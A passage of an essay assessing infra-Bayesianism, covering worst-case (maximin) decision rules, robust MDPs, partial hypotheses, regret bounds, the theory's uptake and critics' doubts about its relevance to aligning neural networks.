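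Independent groups can also agree for reasons unrelated to soundness. The minimum over a convex set of distributions is easy to work with, because duality often turns it into a problem with a few unknowns and any lower bound proved for it holds for the whole set. Suppose this convenience gives each group a 0.7 probability of adopting the rule even if it is unsound. Two fully independent adoptions then raise the probability that the rule is sound only from 50 to 57 percent.

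One should also count the groups that knew about maximin and chose something else. Robotics groups mostly chose domain randomization, and DoReMi uses an objective closer to minimax regret.

Better examples of independent agreement come from outside infra-Bayesianism. Kuhn and colleagues report that control engineers developed similar worst-case ideas on their own, to design systems that stay stable and perform well when their parameters vary. Ou and Bi say that Iyengar proposed his version of robust MDPs independently of Nilim and El Ghaoui. El Ghaoui had helped revive robust optimization in the late 1990s, so he and Nilim had a separate route to the idea.

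Kuhn and colleagues also cite studies from psychology and neuroscience as support for the worst-case criterion. In one of them, rhesus macaques offered gambles for juice avoided the ones with unknown odds.

This is weak support for a rule of choice, since people and monkeys share plenty of habits that nobody would build into a machine. (They also have common ancestors.)

### The same rule, but not always the same idea

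Both groups reached the same decision rule, but it is doubtful that their ideas were otherwise the same. Another alignment researcher had designed a pessimistic agent that also judges actions by their worst case over a set of models. Kosoy thought the two projects were very different. The pessimistic agent was meant to avoid traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo, and its guarantees assumed realizability. Its designer replied that they were proving very different sorts of things about similar objects.

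The same could be said of robust planning. Agreement on maximin gives little support to the parts of infra-Bayesianism that robust planners never adopted, such as hypotheses that leave most of the world unspecified.

The idea of partial hypotheses has some independent support. Kosoy and Pathak point to work on *partial concept classes*, in which a hypothesis may answer "don't know" for some inputs. They consider a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David even closer to theirs. Each of its hypotheses gives a set of acceptable labels for an input, and the learner succeeds by guessing any of them. This work belongs to the mainstream theory of classification. If the researchers arrived at partial hypotheses without help from alignment research, as seems likely, their work is stronger evidence for infra-Bayesianism than the whole literature on robust MDPs.

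The update rule may also be a rediscovery. Appel and Kosoy wrote in 2020 that they could find no good way to update a set of environments, so they built one. Kosoy later acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993. Requiring an agent to keep ranking its options as it ranked its plans leaves little freedom in choosing a rule. Two teams started from this requirement and reached the same formula, which is a reason to trust the derivation, but economists still disagree about whether to accept the requirement.

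### What practice lacked

The argument for redundancy starts from a stronger premise, because practitioners did plan for the worst case over sets. But the designer usually supplied the set, or at least its radius. An infra-Bayesian learner must learn which sets are correct while nature is already choosing from them.

Mainstream learning theory handles the lack of a true hypothesis with *agnostic* learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do about as well as the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this works poorly outside simple prediction. In bandit problems, for example, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. There are about a billion policies that pick one of two actions in each of 30 situations, so the guarantee is meaningless until the agent has played about a billion rounds.

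Another approach weakens the adversary by forbidding it to concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes. The distributions that remain form a credal set, so this *smoothed* adversary is a special case of nature in a robust bandit. The learner, however, knows the set from the start. So practitioners already had the worst-case rule but no general method for learning the sets.

### What Kosoy counts as new

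Kosoy says the main novelty is the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, along with consequences such as the treatment of Newcomb's problem. She does not claim the sets or the update rule as the main contribution.

Even this claim is too broad if taken literally. Christopher Anderson published an article on ambiguity aversion in bandit problems in 2012, and *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* appeared in 2019. Lim, Xu and Mannor proved regret bounds for learning in robust MDPs in 2013, although their agent knew the ambiguity sets. This leaves a narrower but still substantial claim to regret bounds for agents that must learn the sets themselves, from broad classes of possible sets.

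The combination has solved at least one problem that outsiders care about, which matters more than who developed it first. Tian and colleagues studied online learning in Markov games because they were interested in multi-agent settings, and Kosoy recognized their result as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes. Appel and Kosoy then improved the rate for robust MDPs from T^(2/3) to √T, though with an impractical algorithm.

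The proof relies on partial hypotheses, so it would not work if every hypothesis had to be a complete model. But nineteen months later, Liu and colleagues achieved the same √T rate for Tian's original game with an algorithm of a different design.

### Partial hypotheses in ordinary prediction

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies partial hypotheses to a standard problem in learning theory, in which a learner predicts labels one at a time and is scored by the number of mistakes it makes. In one example, physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but the driver chooses among the possibilities. A hypothesis h therefore assigns each situation x a set h(x) of possible labels.

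The learner also predicts a set, α. If h* is the true hypothesis and y is the label that appears, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The learner fails if its prediction leaves out what happens or includes something that the true hypothesis excludes. If only the first counted as a failure, the learner could always predict "anything" and never be wrong.

This makes learning harder. Suppose one of 1,000 lamps is always on, while each of the others may be on or off. In every round, the learner is shown a lamp and has to predict either "on" or "on or off". Nature can keep an ordinary lamp on for as long as the learner predicts "on or off", and switch it off as soon as the learner predicts "on". If the learner predicts "on or off" for the lamp that is always on, it makes a mistake every time and never finds out. In the worst case, even the best learner makes 999 mistakes. With 1,000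 hypotheses that each predict a definite "on" or "off", a learner that follows the majority of the hypotheses not yet ruled out makes at most nine mistakes.

In the ordinary theory, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that partial hypotheses add a third possibility, growth at about √N. The same three rates occur in a problem called *apple tasting*, in which the learner gets feedback only when it predicts "yes", just as one must bite into an apple to learn whether it is good. Kosoy explained the match by showing how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same number of unavoidable mistakes. The result is unlikely to have a commercial use, but it connects partial hypotheses to a question that mainstream theorists had already asked independently.

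### Who uses the results

Mainstream venues have accepted the work. Appel and Kosoy published their regret bounds at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, and Kosoy's bandit paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that summer.

Infra-Bayesian authors cite the literature on robust MDPs, bandits and imprecise probability at length, but are cited much less in return. Most of the papers that build on their results come from Kosoy and a few collaborators. The paper by Aryal and colleagues is a partial exception. Its 15 authors wrote the first implementation through SPAR, a mentorship programme that also funded it, so the paper is a sign of interest among people entering alignment research more than among specialists in robust learning. The clearest case of outside use is by Liu and colleagues, who compare their benchmark and bounds with Appel and Kosoy's. Neither Kuhn and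 colleagues' survey nor Ou and Bi's review mentions infra-Bayesianism in its opening history, but both date from 2024, before most of the infra-Bayesian regret bounds existed.

Counting papers that use the word "infra-Bayesian" would miss some of the theory's influence, because its authors have been dropping the term. Alignment readers know the 2025 conference paper as *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, but its official title and abstract refer only to "robust" models. "Imprecise bandits" are likewise now called "robust bandits", so a specialist could use these theorems without hearing of infra-Bayesianism.

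The older presentation was an obstacle. Kosoy estimated that only three people fully understood the original posts in 2023, and that year someone offered a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory. Because its notation is obsolete, the original introduction now opens with a note directing newcomers elsewhere.

Low uptake after six years is weak evidence about a theory's eventual value. Allen Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973, and according to Kuhn and colleagues it was long neglected before researchers revived it in the late 1990s. This example is subject to survivorship bias, however, because most neglected ideas stay neglected and are rarely surveyed.

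The conclusion that infra-Bayesianism added nothing to practice appears correct for the systems people use in 2026. But one could say the same of much recent theory about robust MDPs, including Liu and colleagues' √T algorithm, which is also impractical. If a lack of practical use makes a theory worthless, the complaint also applies to much work outside alignment research.

### Is maximin sound, and is the formalism useful?

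The history cannot settle whether maximin is a sound rule, but there is more direct evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms show what one has to accept to use the rule. Kosoy uses it because an agent with low maximin regret has a guaranteed reward under any true law in its class, while planning for the best case would guarantee nothing comparable. This argument is equally strong whether or not economists also thought of it, and its weakness is that somebody has to supply laws that are both true and informative.

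Whether infra-Bayesianism is useful depends largely on those laws. Matolcsi, who spent about three months studying the theory on a research fellowship, suspects that they would have to be unfeasibly detailed for an agent to do well. If so, infra-Bayesian agents would have much the same problem as Bayesian ones. He still thought the theory improved on classical learning theory for environments that no hypothesis describes exactly, but he could not tell by how much.

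His main complaint in 2023 was that the theory had many definitions and few results. In his view, few good properties had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximizes expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. He hoped that somebody would report on progress in a year or two.

Kosoy and her collaborators have since proved regret bounds for bandits and robust MDPs, and found a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of bandits. These results do not help with traps, which Matolcsi considered AIXI's most serious shortcoming. In a bandit problem or an episodic MDP, every round or episode gives the agent a fresh start, so no mistake is permanent.

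Matolcsi had a more alarming objection to *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later extension in which an agent values the computations that the universe runs. For mathematical reasons, the agent cannot give any computation a negative value. It would therefore accept the creation of a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream is worth something and the torment counts as zero. Kosoy regards this as a serious problem. Her best answer at the time was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that the agent could use for something better. Matolcsi did not find this reassuring. The objection does not affect the regret bounds, but it matters for alignment because Kosoy's proposal for a safe AI relies on an agent of this kind.

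### Napoleon and the ideal agent

Even a sound and useful theory of ideal agents might not help anyone align a neural network. Proponents hope that capable systems approximate an ideal that is easier to understand than the systems themselves. Matolcsi illustrates this with chess. Nobody can read a grandmaster's brain or the network inside DeepMind's AlphaZero, but both play somewhat like the minimax algorithm, which searches every line of play to the end. One can prove that minimax never falls for scholar's mate, a four-move trap, and then expect that a strong player won't either.

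Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any ideal for this to work. He imagines them as about as capable as Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller combined, with the ability to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals, pursued them fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed. He may even have been slightly more infra-Bayesian than Bayesian, since he presumably prepared for bad outcomes he could not assign odds to. But understanding the mathematical difference between the two theories would not have helped a British general predict Napoleon's next move, or helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

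The analogy is good, but it proves less than it seems to, because the general and the teacher had to deal with a mind that already existed or was developing without their design. People who build an AI choose its training objective and can, in principle, choose its learning algorithm. Kosoy's plan includes building powerful AI on principles that people understand, and developing the theory of deep learning until people can say in what respects a trained network approximates an ideal agent. Matolcsi expects neither to happen in time. He thinks that poorly understood training methods will produce transformative AI first, and that even a successful theory of the brain or of deep learning would describe something quite unlike an ideal agent. The dominance of large neural networks so far supports his view.

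Supporters of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's wider research programme, answer that its aim was always to understand what agents can learn and to prove guarantees about how they behave, not to raise benchmark scores. Kosoy and Pathak describe alignment itself as a learning problem, in which an AI with partial information about its users' goals, other agents and the world has to steer events towards what its users want.

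Realizability fails in such a world even when data is plentiful. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to play well against every member of the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice's strategy is in the class, then Bob's has to be outside it, so Alice faces an opponent she had ruled out. More computing power doesn't help her, because Bob can have more too. Finding a natural, general class that contains its own learners is called the *grain of truth* problem, and Kosoy and Pathak still list it as open.

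This is a good reason to study partial hypotheses, but it does not show how to apply them to a language model. One commenter on the alignment forums suggested that a competitive infra-Bayesian system would probably be a change to the loss function, the optimizer or the software around an AI agent, meant to make the agent generalize more cautiously. It would then compete directly with group DRO and other existing robust training methods, so benchmark scores would matter after all.

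If the aim is understanding, it needs a different test. An efficient learner for robust MDPs whose laws suit a realistic task would be a good start. An experimentally confirmed prediction about how trained networks behave outside their training data would answer Matolcsi better, provided it couldn't be derived from ordinary learning theory.
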